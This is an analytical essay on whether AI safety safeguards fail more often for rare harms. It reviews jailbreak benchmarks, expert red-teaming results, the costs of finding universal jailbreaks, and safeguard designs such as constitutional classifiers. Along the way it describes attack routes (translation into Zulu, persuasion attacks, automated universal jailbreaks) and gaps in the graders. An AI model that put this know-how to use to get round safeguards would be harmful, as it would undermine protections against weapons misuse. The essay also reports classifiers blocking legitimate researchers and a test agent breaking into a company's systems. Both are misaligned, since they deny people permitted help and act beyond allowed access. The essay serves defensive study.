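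The gap between English and other languages is smaller when the translations are closer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9.3%. The true rate in English could be as high as about 4%, so the difference is probably real, although machine translation and an automatic judge add some noise. According to the note, translation attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in 2023. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that developers have closed much of the gap.

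Safety training can also work less well in languages other than English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without it in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced the models' usefulness more than it did in English, and in many of those languages it also provided weaker protection.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety in English with their safety on a mixed set of four languages. The strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got perfect safety scores on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the mixed set. A quarter of that set is in English, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49. Models can therefore be equally safe across languages, at least in languages that developers have reason to cover.

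A rare hazard in an English request should be easier for a model to handle than a request in a rare language. But untested hazards are harder for a developer to find than untested languages, because there are lists of languages but no comparable list of every hazard a model might know about.

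## Jailbreak success by harm category on public benchmarks

A jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, sorted into categories, that researchers try on many models with and without attacks. If safeguards against rare harms are fragile, models should often comply with requests about niche weapons. The best-defended models mostly refuse these requests, though category scores are easy to misread.

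### Sixteen kinds of policy violation

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, merged the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories with ten questions each. They tried 17 attacks on nine models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. These are ten of the categories, averaged over models and attacks:

| Category | Answered when asked directly | Answered under attack |
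|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 40% |
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 42% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% |
| Disinformation | 8% | 49% |
| Third-party rights violation | 29% | 54% |
| Adult content | 83% | 64% |
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 67% |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% |

Terrorist content had the lowest attack success rate of the 16 categories, and political activities had the highest. Chu and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during safety training pay less attention to harms that seem mild, or that companies choose to be more permissive about them.

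Much of the difference between categories comes from how often models answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. In six categories, models answered 78% to 94% of direct requests, and the attacks lowered those rates. Some attacks garble the request, and the wording of the jailbreak often triggers refusals in models such as Llama 3.1.

A rough correction is possible. If *d* is the share of requests that models answer directly and *a* the share they answer under attack, the attack overturned about

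(*a* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

of the refusals. This assumes that attacks never turn an answer into a refusal, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. In the nine categories where models answered under 30% of direct requests, the formula gives between 32% for terrorist content and 45% for disinformation. The raw attack success rates for the same nine categories run from 37% to 56%, so the correction removes about a third of the spread.

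None of the benchmark's 16 categories is specifically about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and people often write about terrorism and politics. The benchmark therefore mostly compares severe harms with mild ones, rather than rare harms with common ones.

One result for Llama 3.1 may be more relevant to rarity. The attack that worked best on this model overall never succeeded on terrorist content, but translating requests for it into Zulu succeeded 40% of the time. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model has extra protection against particular English phrases, and that the first attack left those phrases unchanged. Such protection would also miss an obscure hazard whose name no developer had thought to include.

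### Weapons compared with ordinary crime

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 prompts that human testers wrote to get past safeguards. Of the prompts, 180 concern CBRN weapons and explosives, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern criminal and financial activity. The work comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and model evaluations.

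Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains particular kinds of useful detail. Three language models vote on each question, and the risk score is the percentage of questions with a majority "yes", averaged across answers. The score isn't an attack success rate, because a score of 50 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all were half harmful.

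| Model | CBRN and explosives | Political violence and terrorism | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.5 | 33.9 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version) | 65.4 | 59.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 47.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of all 26 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 45.4 |

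Seventeen models scored lower (better) on weapons than on crime, one scored the same and eight scored higher. All seven Claude entries and all four of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models did better on weapons. All four Llama models did worse on weapons, by one to nine points.

This is evidence against rarity being the main cause. These models probably learned from broadly similar web text, so rarity in pretraining should shift their results in the same direction. Instead, the direction depends largely on who developed the model, which suggests that the developer's choices matter more.

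The two Claude models in the table support this. Claude Opus 4's weapons score is 24 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while its crime score is less than two points lower. Safeguards that cover only weapons would produce this pattern, and the UK AI Security Institute has noted that some safeguards cover a single category. Opus 4 refused only 2.6% of harmless prompts on similar topics, so its low weapons score isn't the result of refusing everything on the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an even lower weapons score, 11.0, but it refused 27.8% of the harmless prompts.

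Knight and colleagues worried that developers would invest too little in guarding against these hazards because they are unlikely, however severe. Some developers may have done so, but Anthropic, at least, seems to have done the opposite.

### Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological requests

A single score for all these weapons could hide a weak spot. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, report the four kinds separately. They work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe. They gave ten models 50 prompts of each kind, both directly and with two types of attack, and two human raters classified every answer. The median success rates were:

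- chemical: 71.3%
- biological: 65.7%
- radiological: 58.2%
- nuclear: 55.1%

These medians don't separate direct requests from attacks, so they can't show which refusals are most fragile. They also don't follow any obvious order of rarity. Nuclear weapons have been written about widely since 1945, while radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, get far less attention. Yet requests about radiological weapons succeeded only three points more often than those about nuclear weapons, and less often than those about biological or chemical weapons. Nobody seems to have counted how often each kind appears in training text, so we can only guess which are rarer there.

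The prompts for each kind of weapon are split equally between requests for facts, instructions on a process, new ideas and help with synthesis. A difference between weapons therefore can't come from one set having more of the easier tasks.

### Crimes that earlier benchmarks left out

In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) based their categories on criminal law instead of company policies. Their 630 prompts cover 76 types of crime, drawn mainly from California law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have followed. They tested 16 models with direct requests and up to nine attacks. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each answer from 1, for a refusal or useless reply, to 5, for highly detailed harmful information.

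The paper groups the crimes by victim and concludes that models are more exposed to attacks involving harm to society than to those involving harm to individuals, but the difference is tiny. Averaged over the nine attacks on eight Gemini and GPT configurations, the published scores are 2.76 for crimes against property, 2.68 for crimes against society and 2.59 for crimes against people. The scores of individual answers often have a standard deviation above 1. Property crimes also had the highest average in five open models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, so they are the group that stands out, if any does.

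A comparison between groups of crime can miss differences if the attack is too weak or too strong. When asked directly, OpenAI's o1 scored 1.0 for all four groups, and under the strongest attack it scored 4.6 or 4.7 for all of them. Neither test could reveal a difference between groups, because o1 refused almost every request in the first and almost none in the second. Under a persuasion attack of intermediate strength, it scored 2.7 for crimes against animals and between 1.7 and 1.9 for the other three groups.

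Crimes missing from public benchmarks may also be rare in safety training, because developers can use those benchmarks to find weaknesses and train against them. The result most relevant to rarity comes from Tseng and colleagues, who compared three crime types missing from earlier benchmarks with familiar ones and found higher scores for the new types under the vast majority of attacks. Embezzlement, another crime missing from earlier benchmarks, was often among the highest-scoring types.

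This is the best support for the rarity hypothesis in these benchmarks, but it concerns crimes that are rare in safety training, which may still be common in other training text. Embezzlement, for example, is often in the news, so a model has seen plenty of text about it. Some of the neglected crimes also overlap heavily with legal activity. The new types include lotteries, horse racing and the slaughter of animals, which the benchmark defines as killing them "for food or other purposes". Models may answer such requests more readily because they look innocent.

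### How little ten or twenty prompts can show

Seventy-six types and 630 prompts work out at about eight prompts per type. To see how uncertain a rate from so few prompts is, suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of *n* prompts. Wilson's method gives this 95% interval for the rate we would find with a very large number of similar prompts:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

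| Prompts in the category | Interval if 10% of answers are harmful | Interval if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% to 40% | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 3% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 7% to 15% | 43% to 57% |

If two categories have 20 prompts each, and one has two failures while the other has ten, their confidence intervals just touch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 50%, a researcher needs about 90 prompts in each category. JailbreakBench, a popular public benchmark, has 100 questions across its ten categories.

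*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared a new safety-training method with an older one, Safe-RLHF, on 120 jailbreak prompts that neither model had seen. The model trained with the older method gave 98 unsafe answers, and the one trained with the new method gave 14. The intervals for these rates, 74% to 88% and 7% to 19%, are too far apart for chance to explain the gap. The scoring model that judged the answers had also guided the new method's training, which probably biased the results in its favor. The overall difference is still convincing, but it shows almost nothing about how jailbreak success varies by harm category.

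If those 120 prompts were spread evenly over ten categories, each category would have 12 prompts, and the new method would typically have one or two failures in each. One failure in 12 gives an interval of 1% to 35%, and three give 9% to 53%. A table of results by category would be mostly noise, even though one category would appear three times as risky as another.

Testing more models doesn't make up for having few questions. Each category's average in *JailbreakRadar* combines 133 pairings of an attack with a model, but all 133 use the same ten questions. If success rates varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over ten questions would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The difference between terrorist content at 37% and physical harm at 42% could then be due to chance, though the difference between terrorist content and political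 activities would still be too large for chance to explain.

The same caution applies to the rates for each kind of CBRN weapon. Treated as simple percentages of 50 prompts, the intervals are about 58% to 82% for chemical weapons and 41% to 68% for nuclear weapons, so the order of the four kinds could easily change with new prompts.

Rankings of many small categories are even less reliable. Tseng and colleagues list the three highest-scoring crimes for each model and attack. GPT-3.5 got the maximum average score of 5 on false imprisonment and human trafficking under three attacks, but that type has only two prompts. Two harmful answers out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 34%. Genocide and war crimes, which also often reached the top three, have two prompts as well. Small categories tend to fill both ends of any ranking because their averages vary more by chance. A rare harm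 is likely to have few prompts on a benchmark, so its safeguards are especially likely to look much weaker or stronger than they are.

### Unequally difficult prompts

More prompts would shrink the intervals but wouldn't make the categories comparable, because the prompts in one category may be harder to refuse. Suppose a model answers 10% of blatant requests and 50% of subtle ones, whatever the subject. A category where 80% of the prompts are blatant will have a failure rate of 18%, and one where 20% are blatant will have a rate of 42%, even though the safeguard is the same for both.

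The choice of prompts can change the success rate substantially. Kumar, Birur and colleagues tested the same ten models on their own set of CBRN prompts and on the 180 weapons prompts from *FORTRESS*, which were written to defeat safeguards. Without any added attack, the median success rate was 33.8% on the first set and 60.3% on the second. The two sets cover much the same subject, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between chemical and nuclear weapons. Success also varied with the kind of help requested, from 68.1% for help with synthesis to 92.9% for enhancing a dangerous material.

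*FORTRESS* scores measure how far successful attacks carry over to other models, not how hard each harm category was to break in the first place. Testers kept revising each prompt until it worked on one of the models they were using. If weapons safeguards were stronger, testers could compensate by working longer on those prompts, and the benchmark would show less of the difference.

### Harm clarity

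A request has high harm clarity if it has few innocent uses. A request for help killing a crowd has high harm clarity, while a borderline request, such as one for a campaign speech, has low harm clarity.

The six categories that models answered most readily in *JailbreakRadar* nearly all have low clarity. They include political activities, adult content and impersonation.

Automatic judges' scores can differ sharply on requests with low clarity. One prompt in *LJ-Bench* asks how to create a convincing fake dating profile without revealing one's identity. The same answer scored 1 from o3-mini, which classed it as ordinary privacy advice, 4 from GPT-4o-mini, and 3 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tseng and colleagues deliberately assume that everyone who asks has criminal intentions. This makes sense for a stress test, but it means many reasonable answers count as failures. Knight and colleagues left out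 offensive cyber operations partly because they couldn't separate legitimate uses from harmful ones.

Obscure weapons tend to have few innocent uses, so requests about them are usually more clearly harmful than requests about fraud. When a benchmark compares the two, that difference could hide an effect of rarity. A fairer test would compare requests about an obscure weapon and a famous one that are equally hard to excuse.

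### Judges who aren't chemists

The judges in at least two of these benchmarks miss technical errors, which can make a rare weapon look riskier than it is.

The panel of three judges in *FORTRESS* agreed with human reviewers 88% to 90% of the time in each of the three areas. This suggests that the judging was consistent across areas, but it is weaker evidence that the judging was accurate. The reviewers were professional testers with degrees ranging from medicine to comparative literature, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these testers lack the specialist knowledge of a real attacker. A typical question is whether the answer gives specific quantities, and a wrong quantity would still get a "yes". Chu and colleagues also say they lack the expertise to assess the quality of the answers they collected.

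Suppose specialists found that 60% of the useful-looking details about weapons were correct, and 90% of those about crime. The average risk score would fall from 41 to about 25 for weapons, and from 45 to about 41 for crime. Weapons would then look much safer than crime because the models knew less about weapons, even though their refusal rates had not changed.

Judges can also be misled by alarming words. Pandit and colleagues tested the scoring model from Safe-RLHF on 466 answers that its own dataset labelled safe, and it classified 422 of them as unsafe. They attribute this to sensitivity to alarming keywords, which can appear even in a refusal. Such a judge would overstate jailbreak success in categories full of familiar alarming words. It might also miss a harmful answer about an agent whose name it doesn't recognize, which would understate jailbreak success for the rarest hazards.

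### Sorting the results by direction

This table sorts the results by whether they fit the idea that safeguards against rarer harms are more fragile:

| Study | Comparison | Result | Fits the rarity hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | Three crime types missing from earlier benchmarks, against familiar types | New types scored higher under most attacks | Yes, for safety-training rarity |
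| Knight and colleagues, eight models | CBRN and explosives against crime | Weapons scored higher | Yes, but the gaps are under ten points |
| Knight and colleagues, 17 models | CBRN and explosives against crime | Weapons scored lower, by up to 29 points | No |
| Chu and colleagues | 16 policy categories | Terrorist content lowest, political activities highest | No, though neither subject is rare in text |
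| Kumar, Birur and colleagues | Four kinds of CBRN weapon | Chemical highest, nuclear lowest | Unclear, since nobody has counted the subjects |
| Tseng and colleagues | Crimes against people, property and society | Differences under 0.2 on a five-point scale | Unclear, for the same reason |

None of these studies labels its categories by how often they appear in pretraining text, safety-training data or user traffic. The categories come from laws and company policies, so readers have to judge which ones are rare. Weapons of mass destruction are probably rare in user traffic, since few people seem to ask chatbots about them. If so, the results from Claude and the o-series show that a developer can guard against a rarely requested harm better than against ordinary crime. Rarity in pretraining text is harder to judge from these results, because a model may refuse requests about famous pathogens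 but answer some about obscure ones, and an average over 30 prompts about biological weapons can hide that difference.

The models are also old for late 2026. A category that was poorly defended in GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 may be well defended now, and new safeguards on one category can completely change how the categories rank, as happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

A direct test looks feasible with existing methods. Researchers could write about a hundred requests that state a harmful purpose plainly and leave a blank for the weapon's name, like the templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They could fill the blank with weapons of similar severity that appear at very different rates in the training text of an open model such as OLMo, so that frequency would change while wording, clarity and difficulty stayed nearly the same. After discarding requests that the model answers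 directly, they would apply attacks of several strengths and compare the shares of refusals overturned for rare and common weapons. They would only need to record whether the model refused, so they could stop each answer after its first few words and never collect hazardous instructions.

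## Expert tests of deployed systems

Expert testers, or red-teamers, can keep attacking a finished product, with all its classifiers running, until an attack works, rather than sticking to a fixed set of prompts. Their results are the strongest evidence against the rarity hypothesis, because in several leading systems the safeguards against helping with biological weapons are the hardest to break, even though very few people ask for such help.

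### Ten minutes or seven hours

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. They timed how long an expert needed to find one for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second took over 7 hours because the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse as "one of the most heavily defended domains".

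AISI often found safeguards in other categories much easier to break, even in the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) says the team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies doesn't list the other categories, but most harms are probably more common in user requests than biological weapons are. If so, the safeguards against the rarer harm took about 30 times longer to break, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

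Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training for some requests. The timing supports this, since AISI saw the improvement in biology after several companies had added such safeguards.

A rival explanation is that models have become better at understanding requests. If weak representations were the main reason safeguards fail, more capable models should be much more robust, since they presumably represent rare hazards better. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so this comparison doesn't directly test safeguards against rare hazards.

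Hours of expert work are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges, and a safeguard that takes a long time to break isn't necessarily secure. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time an expert needs to find one by hand may matter less in future.

### The same attacks in five domains

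FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, made a more controlled comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined widely available jailbreaking methods into 1,500 attacks and ran them on leading models from four companies. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. An attack counts as universal if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain.

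This table shows the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations, for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools:

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | over $14,200 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | over $14,200 | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
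| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means that the researchers found no universal jailbreak and are 95% confident that, if one exists, finding it this way would cost at least that much. The cost for chemical weapons therefore differs more than a hundredfold between models. Within Grok 4.5, the costs for biological and chemical weapons differ just as much.

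Timm and colleagues also put each of the 360 requests to each model ten times without an attack. The models refused nearly every time, so the results under attack reflect how fragile the safeguards are. Gemini gave a harmful answer at least once to one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15 requests.

Failure to recognize the harm doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers asked the models to label each of the 360 requests as harmful or safe, Gemini either labelled every one harmful or blocked it, and Grok did the same for all but one. Half of the requests were technical questions that didn't state a harmful purpose. I argued earlier that recognition is probably the weakest part of safeguards against rare harms, and this result is evidence against that for the hazards tested. But a language model drafted most of the requests, so they probably leave out hazards that models barely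 know. An attack might also disguise a request that the model would recognize if asked plainly.

The pattern of blocking helps to explain why biology held up. The next table shows the share of direct requests that the companies' systems blocked before the model began to answer:

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
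| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |

Google evidently had a filter for biology and almost nothing equivalent for the other four domains. But this kind of blocking doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 1% of direct chemical requests at this stage and still resisted every attack, so other layers must have protected it. Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of such requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break by this measure.

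Grading errors could have made the biological safeguards look stronger than they were. In a check against human labels, the automatic graders missed 33% of successful biological jailbreaks, compared with 11% for cyber. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. But the graders can detect universal biological jailbreaks, since they recorded ten in Grok 4.3, an earlier version.

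Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, even under the attacks the red-teamer designed. In the other four domains, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Biological weapons didn't become a more common subject between the two releases, so the developer most likely improved its protection for biology and neglected the other domains.

The smaller differences among the four weaker domains are poor evidence for an effect of rarity, because the ranking reverses between two reasonable ways of calculating cost. Cyber is probably the most common subject of the four, and in the first table it costs the most to break in both Grok and Gemini, which fits the hypothesis. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyber in Grok 4.5 and describes it as the model's weakest domain. That figure seems to be a simple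 average cost per jailbreak found, while the figures in the table also count the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and give less weight to near-duplicates.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tested, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Rarity may not affect this model's refusals, or the attacks may have been too strong to reveal an effect.

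A much-publicized result from Cisco, a networking and security company, has limited relevance to rare harms. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives attack success rates of 8% to 88%. In Cisco's own report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), that range covers attacks over several messages for many kinds of harmful content. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have. The Next Web also relays a claim that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from three chatbots within five turns, but it gives no success rate for biology alone. In the single-message tests, safeguards were weakest for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, none of which is rare.

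### Effort, or an easier problem?

Developers may have put more work into biology, or biology may be easier to defend. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, thinks both are true. He says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that companies started with biology, that their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to be ready. Biology also has a clearer boundary than chemistry between acceptable and dangerous requests. International treaties already name the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

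The blurred boundary can't fully explain why Grok's and Gemini's chemistry safeguards are weak, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same attacks. It probably means that developers must either take longer to build safeguards or accept more refusals of harmless requests. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

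Companies also differ in how much priority they give to fixing jailbreaks. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing such problems isn't on its roadmap.

I think the companies' effort explains most of what these tests found. Requests about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are presumably about as rare as requests about biological weapons, yet two of the four companies had strong safeguards only for biology. Safeguards against harms that are rare in user traffic can therefore be strong, but they aren't always.

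### How developers protect against a rare harm

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* shows how a developer can build protection without waiting for real users to make dangerous requests:

1. The developer writes a policy, or constitution, that lists which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. A language model writes many synthetic requests and answers for each kind of content. The developer then varies them, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
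3. The developer trains classifiers on these examples, along with harmless requests that help to prevent false alarms.
4. Experts attack the system, and the developer uses what they find to improve it.

This procedure removes two of the three kinds of rarity as obstacles. Traffic rarity doesn't matter for training because the examples are synthetic, and the developer can produce as many as it wants for each hazard. Pretraining rarity could still matter in the second step, since a model that knows little about a hazard may write poor examples of it.

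Anthropic first tested a prototype with 183 outside participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation.

In a later public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be fully universal. The result shows that dedicated protection can work for chemistry too, though this protection was far from unbreakable. An automatic grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that a real attacker would lack.

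The first classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer system that increases it by about 1%. Computing requirements are therefore no longer a good reason to protect against only one kind of weapon.

Nuclear weapons posed a different problem because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. After a year of red-teaming Claude, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier and generate hundreds of test prompts. The agency checked the results, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

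The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in this test and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reports these figures. Overall, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so dividing the overall error rate (3.8%) by the miss rate (5.2%) gives the harmful share. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could be almost 4%, so the test can't show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use.

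Anthropic found some false alarms in real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier achieves much. According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf considers the classifier pointless if Claude never learned nuclear secrets. This objection concerns what an attacker could gain rather than how fragile the safeguard is.

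### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a billion requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 950. It also flags about a million harmless requests, which is over 1,000 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a share *d* of those, and it flags a share *f* of harmless requests, then

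false alarms per true alarm = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*)

With *d* = 95%, this gives:

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | about 1,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | about 530 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly lowers the ratio of false alarms to true ones. With a detection rate of 99%, the second row would still have about 1,010 false alarms for every true one. To match the first row, the developer has to make false alarms 1,000 times rarer.

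When harmful requests are rarer in traffic, the classifier refuses more harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. This is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't make the safeguard more fragile, since the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in every row. A developer may think that refusing 1,000 harmless requests is worthwhile to stop one request for a biological weapon, but not to stop one request for a fake review. The same alarm would be far too weak a reason to ban someone's account without further checks.

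Screening in two stages reduces the number of refusals. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the low-compute first stage of Anthropic's newer system flags about 5.5% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so the second stage must clear about 99% of what the first one flags. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 97.5% of the harmful requests it sees, the two together catch about 95%.

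False alarms also limit how many separate classifiers a developer can add. Suppose the developer builds one for each of 50 obscure hazards, and each wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless requests. Together they would refuse 5% of harmless requests, which most users would notice. A single classifier for all 50 should do better, because many of the mistakes would overlap and the developer could set one limit on total false alarms. But it would have to learn 50 subjects and might learn some badly.

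### The cost to legitimate researchers

A classifier's false alarms can fall mostly on a small group of users, which an average rate doesn't show. If 1% of requests are about biology and all the false alarms fall on those requests, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% means that the classifier refuses 5% of harmless biology requests. People who ask about dangerous pathogens for their work probably face a much higher rate.

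The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Restrictions can also affect less serious questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system classified the question as biology and switched to a less capable model.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such refusals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

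The leaderboard doesn't measure how often systems refuse harmless requests, because Timm and colleagues tested only harmful ones. A system that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score on chemistry requests. Claude Fable 5 blocked every direct request in all five domains, which could mean that its classifiers are excellent, very broad or both.

Broad blocking is also less practical for some harms. Gleave points out that writing some kinds of malicious software is much like writing ordinary system software, and that coding tools bring in much of the companies' revenue. Blocking too much can also harm defenders. After one of OpenAI's own test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate because closed models refused to help.

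### Hazards that nobody has listed

Dedicated protection starts with a list of what to block, so someone has to think of the hazard first. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, says in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." In one of Esvelt's tests, Gemini named five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. Safeguards designed mainly for human pandemics may cover threats to livestock less well.

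Outside researchers also have less reason to test for hazards other than well-known weapons. According to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both pay rewards for jailbreaks that produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) content. Someone who discovers that a model helps with an obscure hazard outside those categories may have nowhere to report it and may get no reward.

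AISI found that coverage was uneven within a category, so even a protected category can have gaps. Davies' 5-hour figure applied only to biological requests within the scope of the model's dedicated safeguards. An unusual agent could fall outside that scope even though most people would classify it as a biological weapon.

The rarity hypothesis may well be true for hazards with no dedicated protection, where the main safeguard is the model's general refusal training. The leaderboard offers weak evidence for this. When Timm and colleagues put technical requests directly to Grok 4.5, the model gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries to 7 of 36 requests about radiological and nuclear hazards and to 3 of 36 about cyberattacks. It gave no harmful answers in either domain when the requests stated a harmful purpose. We would expect this pattern if the model recognizes less familiar hazards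 poorly and relies on plain statements of intent. But the 95% intervals for the technical requests, 10% to 35% and 3% to 22%, overlap considerably, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Dedicated classifiers might also share part of this problem. The first stage of Anthropic's newer system is a probe that reads the model's own activations. If the model represents an obscure agent weakly, the probe may receive a weak signal just when the model's refusal is also unreliable. Gleave similarly worries that probes in general make different layers of defence more likely to fail together. Nobody seems to have tested whether such probes miss rare hazards more often than common ones.

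Open-weight models are a further exception, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers. A classifier for a rare weapon therefore doesn't protect the models whose weights a company releases, even if the company spent years building it. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

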